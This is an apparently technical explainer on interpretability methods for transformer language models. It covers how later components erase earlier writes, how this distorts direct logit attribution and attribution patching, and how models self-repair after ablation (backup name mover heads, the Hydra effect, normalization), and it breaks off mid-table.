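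$$\text{PR}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}$$

Here $b$ is the early write, and $a$ is either the stream at a later point or the write of another component. Suppose an early head writes (2, 0, 0), and the stream is then (2, 1, 2). The ratio is 4/4 = 1, so the write is fully present. A later head adds (−1.8, 0, 0.5), which makes the stream (0.2, 1, 2.5) and lowers the ratio to 0.1. The later head's own ratio is −0.9. The ratios can be added (1 − 0.9 = 0.1), so an analyst can divide the erasure among the components responsible.

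A low ratio doesn't show that any component responded to the write. Another head could write a fixed vector that happens to point the opposite way, which would lower the ratio just as much. The ratio can also go above 1 or below 0.

### A head whose output disappears

Janiak and colleagues studied GELU-4L, a four-layer language model with eight heads per layer and a 512-dimensional residual stream. They ran it on 300 samples from its training data and tracked how much of each component's write remained after each layer. The clearest case was L0H2 (head 2 in layer 0, counting from zero). Its projection ratio stayed at about 1 from when it wrote through the end of layer 1, then fell to 0.12 after the attention heads in layer 2.

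Six of the eight heads in layer 2 consistently wrote against L0H2's output. Their combined ratio had a median of −0.907, so they typically removed 90.7% of the write. In a quarter of cases the combined ratio was below −1.128, so they removed more than L0H2 had written.

Janiak and colleagues tested whether the six heads were responding to L0H2 by subtracting L0H2's output from the input to their value matrices. The heads' attention weights stayed the same, and the other components still received L0H2's output. The ratio after layer 2's attention heads was 0.91 instead of 0.12. The team estimates that about 85% of the erasure in layer 2 depends on this path. This rules out a coincidence for most of the effect, because the heads stop writing against L0H2's output when it is removed from their value input.

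The experiments don't establish why the model does this. Janiak and colleagues define erasure as a process in which a component writes, later components use what it wrote, and another component then removes it. They tested the writing and the removal, but they didn't identify any component that uses L0H2's output before it is removed, or check whether anything uses the freed space afterwards.

### Opposite attributions

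Janiak and colleagues next measured the effect on the logits. At every position in 30 samples of training text, they took the model's two most likely next tokens and computed attributions for the difference between the two tokens' logits. Because the erasing heads also have other functions, the team counted only the part of their output that disappeared when those heads couldn't read L0H2's write.

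The attributions of L0H2 and the erasing heads had a correlation of −0.70, and the best-fitting line had a slope of −0.61, so on average the erasing heads cancel about 61% of L0H2's apparent contribution. This can differ from the 90.7% because that figure measures removal along L0H2's write, while an attribution measures along the output direction. The output direction is different for every pair of tokens, and anything else the heads write along it changes the result. The correlation also leaves about half of the variance in the erasing heads' attributions unexplained, so an analyst couldn't apply the 61% as a correction factor to a single prediction.

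### Four misleading prompts

Janiak and colleagues then looked for tokens whose unembedding directions line up with what L0H2 writes, and built a prompt for each:

| Prompt | Top prediction | Second | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" | "bottom" | "top" | 1.07 |
| "I went to university at Michigan" | "State" | "University" | 1.89 |
| A Python class followed by "def" | two underscores | "get" | 3.02 |
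| "The church I go to is the Seventh-day Adventist" | "Church" | "church" | 0.94 |

In each case, L0H2's attribution favoured the model's top prediction, but it hardly changed when the team replaced the head's input with unrelated text of the same length. The same replacement drastically changed the attributions of the heads that had the highest attributions on these prompts. L0H2's attribution therefore doesn't by itself show that the head helps complete the phrase.

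The comparison shows that L0H2 pushes toward "bottom" by about the same amount regardless of the text, so its attribution can't reflect anything about cupboards. The comparison isn't evidence of erasure, because a head with a fixed bias toward "bottom" would give the same result even if no later component removed its write. These prompts have two separate problems, which are that L0H2's write is nearly constant in the relevant direction and that later heads remove most of it. Measuring attributions relative to the head's mean write would address the first problem.

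The test also tracked L0H2's attribution, not the model's preference for "bottom" over "top", so it can't rule out that the head helps indirectly. Because the team chose tokens that matched L0H2's output, the prompts show that such errors can happen but not how often.

### Would adding the attributions fix the problem?

If an early head's attribution is too high because a later head cancels it, adding the two attributions usually doesn't give the right answer. A toy model with two entries in the stream shows why. The logit is the sum of the two entries, with no normalization. An early head writes (2, 0). An MLP layer reads this and writes (0, 1). A later head erases 90% of the early write and also writes 0.5 to the second entry for an unrelated reason.

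| Component | Write | Attribution | Attribution without the early head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early head | (2, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| MLP layer | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Later head | (−1.8, 0.5) | −1.3 | 0.5 |
| Sum | (0.2, 1.5) | 1.7 | 0.5 |

Adding the two heads' attributions gives 0.7, but this includes the later head's unrelated work. Counting only the part of the later head's write that depends on the early head gives 2 − 1.8 = 0.2, which is how much of the early write survives in the logit. But deleting the early head lowers the logit by 1.2, because the MLP layer used the write before the later head erased it.

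The 0.2 is still useful for measuring how much of the write remains at the end. To calculate it, the analyst has to know which components erase the write and how they behave without it, which requires intervening anyway. In GELU-4L, later layers also remove some of what L0H2 wrote, so even a sum over the six heads would be incomplete. The sum wouldn't fix the second problem with L0H2 either, because whatever remained of a constant write would still favour "bottom" on every prompt.

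Janiak and colleagues recommend testing on varied prompts with different correct answers, because averaging over them can cancel spurious attributions. This works for a head like L0H2, which favours the same tokens on every prompt. It wouldn't help with an early head that writes the right answer on each prompt before later layers erase it, because that head's attribution would be positive every time. Activation patching, which they also recommend using alongside direct logit attribution to measure indirect effects, could reveal such a head.

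Their detailed evidence covers one head in one small model, a limitation they acknowledge.

### How long writes last in a larger model

Oskin tested persistence in the twelve-layer, GPT-2-sized model by adding a new vector to the stream just before a chosen layer, at 10% of positions. The vector was a tenth as long as the stream typically was at that depth. Oskin then measured the change this caused in the final stream and computed the cosine between that change and the original vector. (A cosine is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.)

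The cosine was 0.11 for vectors added before layer 2. It ranged from 0.33 to 0.81 for those added before layer 11, the last layer, depending on the kind of direction. Early writes also spread more to other positions. When Oskin added vectors before layer 0, positions without an added vector changed 40% as much as positions with one. For vectors added before layer 11, the figure was 4%.

A cosine of 0.11 can occur even if later layers erased none of the vector, because the final change consists of the vector plus everything later components did in response to it. If that response is at right angles to the vector and nine times as long, the cosine is 0.11 even though the projection ratio is still 1. Oskin describes early writes as buried under what follows, which is different from removal. For direct logit attribution, a buried write is mainly a reason to expect large indirect effects.

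Early writes also become a smaller share of the stream because the stream grows. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* reports that the stream's length increases exponentially with depth in several models. The frozen scale already accounts for this growth.

Oskin added vectors to the stream at different depths, and random directions persisted best at every depth. Vectors along a token's unembedding direction, which is what attributions measure, were the only kind that persisted less well when added just before the last layer than when added one layer earlier, with the cosine falling by 0.122. The last layer therefore seems to respond to predictions already in the stream, as copy suppression would. The model's own writes may behave differently from these inserted vectors.

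### Neighbouring layers that partly cancel

Partial cancellation is common in newer models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what whole layers add to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the writes of adjacent layers partly opposed each other, with an average cosine of about −0.2. Writes from layers further apart did not oppose each other on average, and the pattern was absent in GPT-2 and Phi. If two adjacent writes are equally long, a cosine of −0.2 means the second layer removes a fifth of what the first one wrote.

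Patrawala and colleagues also scaled one layer's write in the next layer's input from zero to twice its original size. The next layer opposed larger writes more strongly, so the opposition is at least partly a response to the write. They interpret this as "propose-and-reject", in which one layer writes several possible features and the next removes those that don't fit the context. They say they didn't test this explanation directly.

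Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, argue that the next layer isn't rejecting anything in particular. They split its projection ratio onto the previous write $v$ into three parts:

$$\text{PR}(c, v) = A + C - D$$

Here $c$ is the next layer's write and $A$ is the attention heads' share of the ratio. $C$ is what the MLP layer would write along $v$ if $v$ were missing from its input. The damping $D$ is how much less the MLP layer writes along $v$ because $v$ is there. The layers cancel when $D$ is larger than $A + C$.

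If the next layer were cancelling particular writes, it should damp the previous layer's write at the same token more than that layer's write at some other token. In all ten models with gated MLP layers, it damped the same token's write slightly less, with ratios from 0.88 to 0.99.

Dam and Gopalakrishnan trace the damping to the shape of the gate. A neuron in these models multiplies a value it reads from the stream by a gate value, which is slightly negative when the gate is closed. Many neurons write partly along the direction they read, so they subtract a little of that direction when the gate is closed. Together, these subtractions shrink an average direction by 15% to 46%, depending on the model, although a fifth to a third of directions grow.

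To test whether closed gates cause the cancellation, they trained Qwen2.5-0.5B further while gradually removing the negative part of the gate. The average cosine between adjacent layers went from −0.184 to +0.021. In a control run with the same training and an unchanged gate, it ended at −0.170. The modified model's loss was 0.165 nats higher, so the two models aren't equally good. Still, the control and the matching result in Llama-3.2-1B make this strong evidence that closed gates cause the cancellation in these models.

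In a gated model, some of a layer's attribution will therefore usually disappear in the next layer, even if no component specializes in erasing. A negative attribution for the next MLP layer may also come from this general shrinkage, so it is weak evidence that the layer opposes the token. The removal of L0H2's write looks more targeted, since 90.7% is about twice the highest average shrinkage in the gated models. But Janiak and colleagues didn't check how much the six heads would shrink an unrelated vector, so they can't say how specific the removal is.

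### Cancellation in gradient estimates

Erasure also makes attribution patching, which estimates patching effects from gradients, less reliable. If later components remove most of a write, its direct and indirect effects are both large but nearly cancel. *AtP* shows that a modest error in one of them can then make the estimated total far too small.

Suppose a write's direct effect is 2 and its indirect effect is −1.8, for a total of 0.2. The direct effect is easy to estimate, but the indirect effect passes through nonlinear steps. If the gradient overstates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, a tenth of the true value, and the component drops far down the ranking.

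*AtP* proposes a fix called GradDrop, which repeats the estimate once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's output. It then sums the absolute values and divides by the number of layers minus one, because blocking the component's own layer always gives an estimate of zero. Suppose the write is in the first layer of a three-layer model and the last layer erases it. Blocking the three layers in turn gives estimates of 0, 0.02 and 2, so the result is 2.02/2 = 1.01.

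This estimate is five times the true effect, but GradDrop has ensured that the component isn't overlooked. *AtP* treats overestimates as a minor problem because the researcher goes on to patch the highest-ranked components, which reveals any that don't matter. GradDrop requires one extra backward pass per layer.

*AtP* reports the ratio of direct to total effect for three neurons in Pythia-12B whose effects plain attribution patching badly underestimated and GradDrop recovered. The ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0. For the second neuron, a direct measure would overstate the total effect about twelvefold, while the gradient estimate greatly understated it. The third has no direct effect, so if cancellation explains its low estimate, the cancellation must be between indirect routes. These ratios come from a single pair of prompts. The near-cancellation tends to depend on the particular pair, and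 GradDrop helped less when *AtP* averaged over many pairs.

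## Compensation after ablation

When a researcher removes a component, later components often change their own outputs, so the model's output changes less than the removed component's attribution predicts. Researchers call this self-repair. They first observed it in the IOI task and later found it in larger models and on ordinary text.

### The name movers and their backups

Wang and colleagues mean-ablated all three name movers to check whether GPT-2 small had any others, and were surprised that the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then repeated the path patching search that had found the name movers, this time on the ablated model. Heads that previously had little effect on the logit difference now increased it the most.

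They kept eight of these heads and called them backup name mover heads. The eight didn't belong to any group they had already identified, and each had an effect above 2%, a cutoff they describe as arbitrary. The heads behave quite differently from each other in the unmodified model:

- Heads 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 act much like name movers, but more weakly.
- Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to "Mary" and the first "John", and copy both.
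- Head 11.2 mostly attends to the first "John" and copies it, which favours the wrong answer.
- Head 9.7 attends to the second "John".

An analyst looking at a normal run would have little reason to expect the last four heads to support "Mary" after the name movers were ablated. The ablation also made the negative heads oppose the correct name less, and head 10.7 began to support it.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this shift in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. They computed direct logit attributions before and after setting the name movers' outputs to zero, using IOI sentences built from a single template. The last component row below is the logit difference minus the heads' contributions.

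| Source of the logit difference | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight backup heads | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.17 |
| MLP layers, embeddings and constants | 0.26 | 0.22 | −0.04 |
| Total | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

The name movers' attributions amount to 98% of the logit difference, but removing the heads lowered it by only 11%. The backup heads supplied only about half of the compensation, although Gong and colleagues credit them with it. The other half came from the remaining heads, whose net contribution to the logit difference changed from negative to positive. The two negative heads are in this group and probably account for much of the change.

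To test whether the backups' response mattered, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers again and held the eight backups at their outputs from the unmodified run. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. This was about half the 1.11 rise in the backups' attributions, perhaps because other heads could still respond.

Backup heads respond gradually as the name movers' outputs shrink. When Gong and colleagues scaled those outputs down in four equal steps instead of deleting them, the average effect of ablating a backup head rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and finally 0.104. The increase was almost the same at each step, with no sign of a threshold.

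Removing all eleven heads lowered the logit difference by 1.30, nearly twice the sum of their separate effects (0.67). About half of the model's preference for the correct name remained, so components beyond the backups must also support it.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Pythia-410M when ten retrieval heads (heads that copy relevant information from earlier in the text) are removed one by one. With each removal, the net response of the backup heads grew and copy suppression weakened, and almost no copy suppression was left after the tenth. The paper also finds repair in OPT and Llama models, but the removed contributions differed in size between models, so we can't compare how well the models compensate.

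### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a larger model on a different task. They used the 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, which has 32 layers, and 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, a dataset of facts for testing methods that edit a model's knowledge. One prompt was "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", where the answer is "baseball".

"The Hydra Effect" measures each attention and MLP layer's impact on the logit of the model's top token in two ways. The unembedding-based impact is the layer's direct logit attribution. The ablation-based impact is the total effect, measured as the change in the logit when the layer's output is replaced with its output on another prompt.

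For most prompts and layers, a layer's direct logit attribution was larger than the impact of ablating it. The two measures also correlated poorly in all but the late layers. The larger attribution was unexpected, because ablating a layer removes its direct contribution and may also deprive later layers of information they need.

To find out why, they compared every layer's attribution before and after ablating a single layer. In their main example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the top token. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off. The other attention layers hardly changed, but many later MLP layers, which had been lowering the top token's logit, now lowered it less.

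McGrath and colleagues then did this for every layer and every prompt. They added up the changes in all the later layers. With a frozen scale, this total equals the ablated layer's indirect effect with the sign reversed. They plotted the total against the ablated layer's direct effect and fitted a straight line, whose slope estimates the share of the lost effect that later layers restore. This share was about 70% for attention layers in the middle of the model. If such a layer had an attribution of 2, ablating it would typically lower the logit by about 0.6. The slope was below 1 at every layer after the 13th, so the compensation was incomplete on average.

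For layer 23, they also report that the fitted line explains 92% of the variance in the later layers' response. This figure measures how predictable the compensation is, not how much of the lost effect is restored. If a model restored exactly a tenth of the lost effect on every prompt, the figure would be 100%.

After ablations in earlier layers, most of the compensation came from other attention layers. By layer 23, almost all of it came from MLP layers that reduced the token's logit less than before. The most predictable compensation in the study was therefore this weaker suppression by MLP layers, although the name "Hydra" suggests one attention layer taking over from another.

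All of this evidence comes from ablating whole layers in one model, on one kind of prompt. Ablating an entire attention layer is a drastic intervention, so ablating a single head might not have caused the same compensation.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single heads on ordinary text. They resample-ablated one head at a time, using its output on unrelated text, and computed

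$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

Self-repair is the change in the logit of the correct next token minus the change in the head's direct effect, measured with the frozen scale. In the paper's example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5. Ablation replaces its output with its output on unrelated text, which contributes little to the token's logit, so the direct effect changes by about −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

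Like the compensation in Chinchilla, this measure is an indirect effect with the sign reversed, so it combines all downstream effects. Suppose the same head also feeds a later head that adds 0.4 to the logit, and that other components add 0.7 when the first head is ablated. The logit then falls by 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.7 = 0.2, and measured self-repair is again 0.3, although the actual compensation was 0.7. A value near zero therefore doesn't rule out compensation. The measure also counts ordinary erasure as repair, because a later layer that always removes part of the head's output has nothing to remove once the head is ablated.

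Self-repair can be negative for two reasons. If the head was lowering the correct token's logit, later components compensate for its ablation by lowering the logit again, so self-repair should be negative. If the head was raising the logit, a negative value means that later components contributed less to the logit without it. Rushing and Nanda call this second case downstream breakage and don't count it as repair.

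They ran the experiment on a million tokens of the Pile for the Pythia models, GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, and on fewer tokens for other models, including Llama-7B. Most heads have a sizeable direct effect on only a few tokens, so for each head they averaged self-repair over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was highest. Many heads in the later layers of these models showed self-repair, so self-repair is not limited to IOI sentences, factual prompts or whole-layer ablations.

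Compensation occurred even after ablating heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B. In that model, the attention heads and the MLP in each layer run in parallel, so only the final normalization comes after the last heads.

The repair was usually partial and varied a lot. Rushing and Nanda picked four heads in Pythia-410M and plotted 5,000 tokens for each. Two heads, head 11 in layer 22 and head 6 in layer 20, were clearly repaired on average, but not at all consistently from one token to the next. Head 14 in layer 20 had large direct effects on some tokens, but these had no clear relationship to the change in the logit after ablation. On some tokens the compensation was larger than the direct effect, so removing a head that supported the correct token made the model more likely to predict it.

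They don't give a single percentage for how much of a direct effect models repair, because dividing by direct effects that are often close to zero produces extreme values, and the results differ too much between heads. An analyst couldn't take the 70% from Chinchilla and multiply every attribution by 0.3 to predict the effect of an ablation.

The averages cover only the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect is largest, so we learn little from them about the other 98%. Rushing and Nanda also acknowledge that they studied only the repair of direct effects, which leaves out heads that work through later layers. Some of those heads may not have backups. They say induction heads and previous-token heads (which attend to the token just before the current one) don't seem to be repaired, but call this evidence anecdotal.

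### How ablation and attribution mislead

Because of compensation, ablation can make a component look unimportant even when it contributes heavily in a normal run. Someone who relied on ablation alone might leave the name movers out of the explanation, even though they account for almost all of the direct effect on the answer. Direct logit attribution captures that contribution but can overstate how much the model depends on it. It gives the name movers nearly all of the credit, which suggests that the model would fail without them, but its performance barely drops when they are ablated.

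In the unmodified model, the eight backup heads look minor by both attribution and ablation. Their attributions add up to 0.57, and ablating all eight lowers the logit difference by 0.30. They become important only when the name movers are missing, so deleting the components with the largest attributions may not remove a behaviour.

Rushing and Nanda think the problem is less serious for finding circuits, the sets of components responsible for particular behaviours. A circuit search only has to separate important components from unimportant ones. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they should still stand out after losing part of their measured effect. However, borderline components could be misclassified, and so could components whose ablation is strongly compensated for, such as the name movers.

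Compensation can also make an incomplete circuit look correct. Wang and colleagues tested a smaller version of their IOI circuit, without the backup or negative heads. When they ablated everything outside it, the smaller circuit's logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's 3.56. Their complete 26-head circuit was off by 0.46, so the smaller circuit looks better on this test.

Removing the same group of heads from both the smaller circuit and the full model revealed the circuit's weakness. The full model performed much better because it could fall back on heads that the smaller circuit lacked. The 26-head circuit did well on this test, but it wasn't complete either. A search for the group of heads whose removal produced the largest gap between this circuit and the full model found a gap of 3.09.

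### Finding backup heads

To find backup heads, we therefore have to ablate the main heads first. Suppose one head supplies the answer only when the name movers don't, and another head does nothing. Ablating either one in the unmodified model has no effect, so the results can't distinguish them. If we ablate the name movers first, ablating the backup removes the answer, while ablating the other head still has no effect.

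Conditional Co-Ablation, or CoAx, turns this into a score. Gong and colleagues ablate each candidate head $u$ twice, once with the primary heads $S$ in place and once without them, and take the difference:

$$\text{score}(u) = E(u \mid S \text{ removed}) - E(u \mid S \text{ present})$$

Here $E$ measures how much ablating $u$ changes the output. It is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its original probability, so a shift that changes every logit by the same amount doesn't count. Subtracting the second term removes heads that were already important before the primary heads were ablated.

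They tested the score on the IOI task, with the three name movers as the primary heads and the other 141 heads as candidates. The aim was to rank the eight known backups above the other candidates. They report the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup. The AUC is 0.5 on average for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one.

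| How the method ranks heads | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of ablating the head in the unmodified model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based method on the unmodified model | 0.665 |
| Effect of ablating the head after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| CoAx: growth in that effect | 0.941 |
| Change in the head's direct logit attribution | 0.971 |

Part of the large improvement from 0.60 to 0.94 comes from using zero ablation. With mean ablation, ranking heads by their effect in the unmodified model already gives 0.753, and CoAx gives 0.974.

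With only eight backups among 141 heads, a ranking can also have a high AUC but be unreliable at the top. CoAx's top eight included only four of the backups, and its top 20 included about six. Some of the other high-ranking heads may be real backups that Wang and colleagues left out, since their cutoff was arbitrary.

Direct logit attribution, computed once before and once after removing the name movers, gets the best score in the table. It takes two runs per prompt, while CoAx takes 284. However, the comparison is biased towards attribution, because Wang and colleagues picked the backups by their direct effects after the same kind of ablation. Attribution also requires the analyst to specify the right and wrong answers, which CoAx doesn't. Attribution's top eight repeatedly included head 10.7, whose attribution rose because it stopped opposing the answer.

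Gong and colleagues reduced this circularity by choosing a second set of five backups without removing any heads. They looked for heads that attend to the correct name and tend to copy names but contribute little to the answer in the unmodified model. CoAx reached an AUC of 0.983 on this set, while single ablation scored 0.444, slightly worse than chance.

CoAx mainly requires knowing in advance which heads are the primary ones. It doesn't need all of them, since one name mover was enough for an AUC of 0.94. But it is sensitive to wrong ones. Adding four unrelated heads to the three name movers lowered the AUC to 0.74. Replacing the name movers with sets of three wrong heads, chosen so that removing them disrupts the model about as much, gave about 0.40.

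If the primary heads are known, finding their backups may not require ablation. Gong and colleagues also ranked heads by how closely the size of their outputs tracked the size of the name movers' outputs across normal runs. This ranking had an AUC of 0.93, almost the same as CoAx's, but removing the heads it chose did not reproduce the effect of removing the known backups as well.

It's unclear how well CoAx works elsewhere, because only the IOI task in GPT-2 small has a published list of backups. In twelve further tests on four groups of primary heads in the same model, Gong and colleagues compared CoAx's scores with how much each head contributed to the repair, which they measured by holding that head at its original output after the ablation. The rank correlation was positive in eleven of the twelve tests but averaged only 0.12.

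They also tested eight other models, removing four induction heads plus ten more that CoAx selected, and measured how much worse each model became at predicting repeated random tokens. In every model, the damage was greater than when the ten were chosen at random, by a factor of 6.7 on average across model families. GradDrop, the gradient method from the previous section, averaged 6.9, even though it doesn't use the ablated model and so can't account for compensation. On average, then, CoAx was no better than GradDrop at choosing heads in these models.

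## Explanations of the compensation

Later components might compensate for an ablated one because they can perform the same function. They might also have been counteracting its effect, so they have less to counteract once it is removed. The final normalization can also restore part of the lost effect without any component changing its output.

### A shorter final stream

An ablation often reduces the norm of the final residual stream, so the final normalization divides by a smaller number and enlarges every remaining contribution to the logits. Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, and a head with no components after it contributes 0.5 of that. If the head's replacement output contributes nothing and the smaller divisor enlarges the remaining 9.5 by 2%, the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. The 2% increase restores 38% of the head's direct effect because it applies to the whole remaining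 logit.

The stream tends to get shorter because a head's write usually points partly the same way as the other writes, especially when several components support the same token. A replacement from unrelated text doesn't line up with those other writes. Rushing and Nanda checked this on a last-layer head in Pythia-160M, using the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was highest. The divisor fell on 91% of these tokens after resample ablation, 99% after mean ablation and 100% after zero ablation. For another last-layer head, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token.

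To estimate how much normalization contributes, they subtracted the changes in all later components' direct effects from the total self-repair and assigned the remainder to normalization. Across many layers, this remainder averaged around 30% of the ablated head's direct effect. The paper also describes it as possibly 30% of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. For example, if a model restores 60% of a head's direct effect and normalization alone restores 30%, normalization accounts for half of the self-repair.

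Rushing and Nanda's 30% figure also depends on how they averaged. Dividing by small direct effects produced extreme ratios, so they set negative ratios to 0% and ratios above 100% to 100%. For example, ratios of 150%, 0% and −150% average 0%, but after this step they average 33%. Rushing and Nanda call the figure directional, and it is better evidence that normalization contributes to the compensation than of how much it contributes.

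They first assumed that models repaired themselves deliberately, but this part of the repair looks more like a side effect of pushing the model into a state that no input produces. To limit it, they suggest freezing the normalization scale or using something other than zero ablation.

### Suppression with less to suppress

In the IOI task, ablating the name movers leaves the negative heads with less to suppress, which offsets part of the loss. McDougall and colleagues measured how much of the compensation this explains. If a later component contributes $x_c$ to the logit difference before the name movers' ablation and $y_c$ after it, its share of the self-repair is

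$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}$$

where the sum covers all components after the name movers. The two negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, had a combined share of 39%. The denominator is a net total, so components that contribute less after the ablation make everyone else's share larger.

Backup heads supplied much of the rest of the compensation. McDougall and colleagues used the heads' weights to calculate how a name mover's output changes where later heads attend. When the name movers predict a name, negative heads attend to it more, while backup heads attend to it less. Ablating the name movers reverses both changes, so the negative heads suppress the name less and the backup heads copy it more. Both effects raise the logit difference.

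The two groups also seem to read different information. McDougall and colleagues removed the part of the name movers' output that lies along the unembedding direction of the correct name, and passed only the edited output to the later heads' queries. Most backup heads responded about as before, so they must rely mainly on some other part of the name movers' output, though the researchers don't know what it represents.

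Negative heads can also compensate for each other. When head 10.7 has already lowered a token's logit, head 11.10 suppresses that token less, so ablating head 10.7 makes head 11.10 suppress it more. The output then changes less than head 10.7's own contribution would suggest. After a name mover is ablated, the compensation instead reduces suppression.

### Neurons that oppose an earlier head

Neurons in MLP layers can compensate in a similar way. If a neuron partly cancels what an earlier head adds to a logit, ablating the head also removes the cancellation. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure.

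One experiment looked for individual neurons behind the compensation by ablating an attention head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M. On the tokens where that layer compensated most, the neuron whose contribution rose most usually had a negative direct effect that became less negative after the ablation. The layer as a whole nearly always supported the correct token, so looking only at the layer's summed direct effect would have hidden this neuron's negative effect.

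A few neurons can have large effects. In Llama-7B, whose MLP layers have 11,008 neurons each, the neuron that compensated most restored at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But which neurons compensate depends on the text. For the Pythia head, no neuron ranked among the top ten compensating neurons on more than 16% of tokens.

Picking the neuron with the largest rise on each token exaggerates this pattern. Even if the ablation changed thousands of neurons at random, some would rise a lot, and those would tend to have started low. Replacing the head's output with an unrelated vector of the same length would show how much of the effect comes from the selection. Rushing and Nanda also estimate that about 40% of the last layer's neurons change slightly, and that these changes mostly cancel. The largest rises can add up to more than the layer's total compensation,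 so they don't measure this mechanism's share of the repair.

### Backup heads as redundancy

Rushing and Nanda suggest that backup heads exist because many components refine the same estimate of the next token. In their account, an early component signals that a name needs to be copied, the first capable head copies it, and that head's output indicates to later heads that the copying is done. If we ablate the first head, the early signal is still there for another head to act on.

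One piece of evidence for this idea is that backup heads copy names on some ordinary text, so they can do this without an ablation. Another is that they start copying names in the IOI task when they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read. However, the idea predicts more widespread backup than researchers have found. Rushing and Nanda also point out that it doesn't easily explain backup in complex circuits, including the one with the S-inhibition heads.

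If several heads can supply the answer, ablating one may barely change the output. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found this pattern in the four backup heads that most resemble name movers (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10). All four have a negative interaction, meaning replacing their output in the original run (noising) has less effect than restoring it in the altered run (denoising). They rank between 4th and 12th of GPT-2 small's 144 heads by denoising effect, but between 15th and 128th by noising effect. Someone who ablated one head at a time would therefore probably miss some of them.

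It would be natural to conclude that the name movers hide these four heads. But when Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the name movers, the effects of 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10 changed by at most 0.02. Other heads changed much more:

| Head | Effect with name movers intact | Effect with name movers ablated |
|---|---|---|
| 10.2 (backup) | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| 11.2 (backup) | −0.36 | 0.24 |
| 10.7 (negative) | −1.25 | 0.27 |

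Each number is the drop in the logit difference when the head's output is replaced. Heads 11.2 and 10.7 both went from lowering the logit difference to raising it.

Head 9.0 and backup head 9.7 can't change their output in response when the name movers are removed. Both run in parallel with name movers 9.6 and 9.9, and before 10.0, so they can't receive anything those heads output. They may still matter more relative to the other heads once the name movers are gone. The negative interaction of 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10 probably comes from something other than redundancy with the name movers.

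### The dose account

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that self-repair has a single explanation. On this account, the components that seem to compensate already respond to the ablated component in a fixed way in the unmodified model, and ablation only changes the input to that response.

An ordinary ablation can't test this because it compares only two states, with and without the component. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the component's signal in steps. They asked four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, to judge statements as true or false. The statements came in pairs that differed in a single fact, so that one was true and the other false. They measured the output by the verdict margin, which is the average logit of the words for the right verdict minus the average logit of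 the words for the wrong one.

In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which they call the core, accounted for 53% to 57% of this margin. They set the core to different values and expressed each value as a dose:

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

Here $v$ is the value they set, $m$ is the midpoint between the core's activations on the two statements, and $\Delta$ is the core's activation on the other statement minus its activation on the current one. If a core neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, the midpoint is 4. On the true statement, setting the neuron to 6 is then a dose of +1, setting it to 4 is a dose of 0, and setting it to 2 is a dose of −1. The unmodified model is always at +1. At 0 the core no longer distinguishes the two statements, and at −1 it signals the opposite verdict.

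Standard ablations also fall on this scale, but the researcher doesn't choose their dose. In this example, zero ablation has a dose of −2, so it goes past removing the core's signal and even past the opposite signal. Mean ablation with an average of 4 has a dose of 0 here, but the same average has a dose of −3 for another pair with activations of 4.4 and 4.2, because those two activations are so close together.

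### The law and its slope

Ahmad and colleagues then measured how later directions responded. A direction here is a unit with a fixed output vector and a variable activation, such as an MLP neuron or a channel of an attention head. At each dose, they replaced the direction's activation with its value on the other statement, whose core they had shifted by a matching amount the opposite way. The resulting fall in the verdict margin is the direction's contribution, $E$. They propose that for doses between −1 and +1,

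$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

The intercept, called "own", is what the direction contributes when the core carries no signal about the verdict. The slope $\gamma$ measures how the direction's contribution depends on the core. A direction with a positive slope, called a relay, passes the core's signal on. A direction with a negative slope, called a counterweight, contributes less when the core's signal is stronger.

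For one neuron in the Mistral model, the intercept is −0.393 and the slope is −0.398. Its fitted contribution is −0.79 in the unmodified model, −0.39 at a dose of 0 and about zero at a dose of −1. An ablation study would show this neuron opposing the answer less when the core is removed.

To see how this can look like repair, suppose the core contributes $2\lambda$ to a logit difference, a later neuron contributes $-0.2 - 0.8\lambda$, and everything else contributes 3.

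| Dose | Core | Later neuron | Everything else | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 (unmodified) | 2 | −1.0 | 3 | 4.0 |
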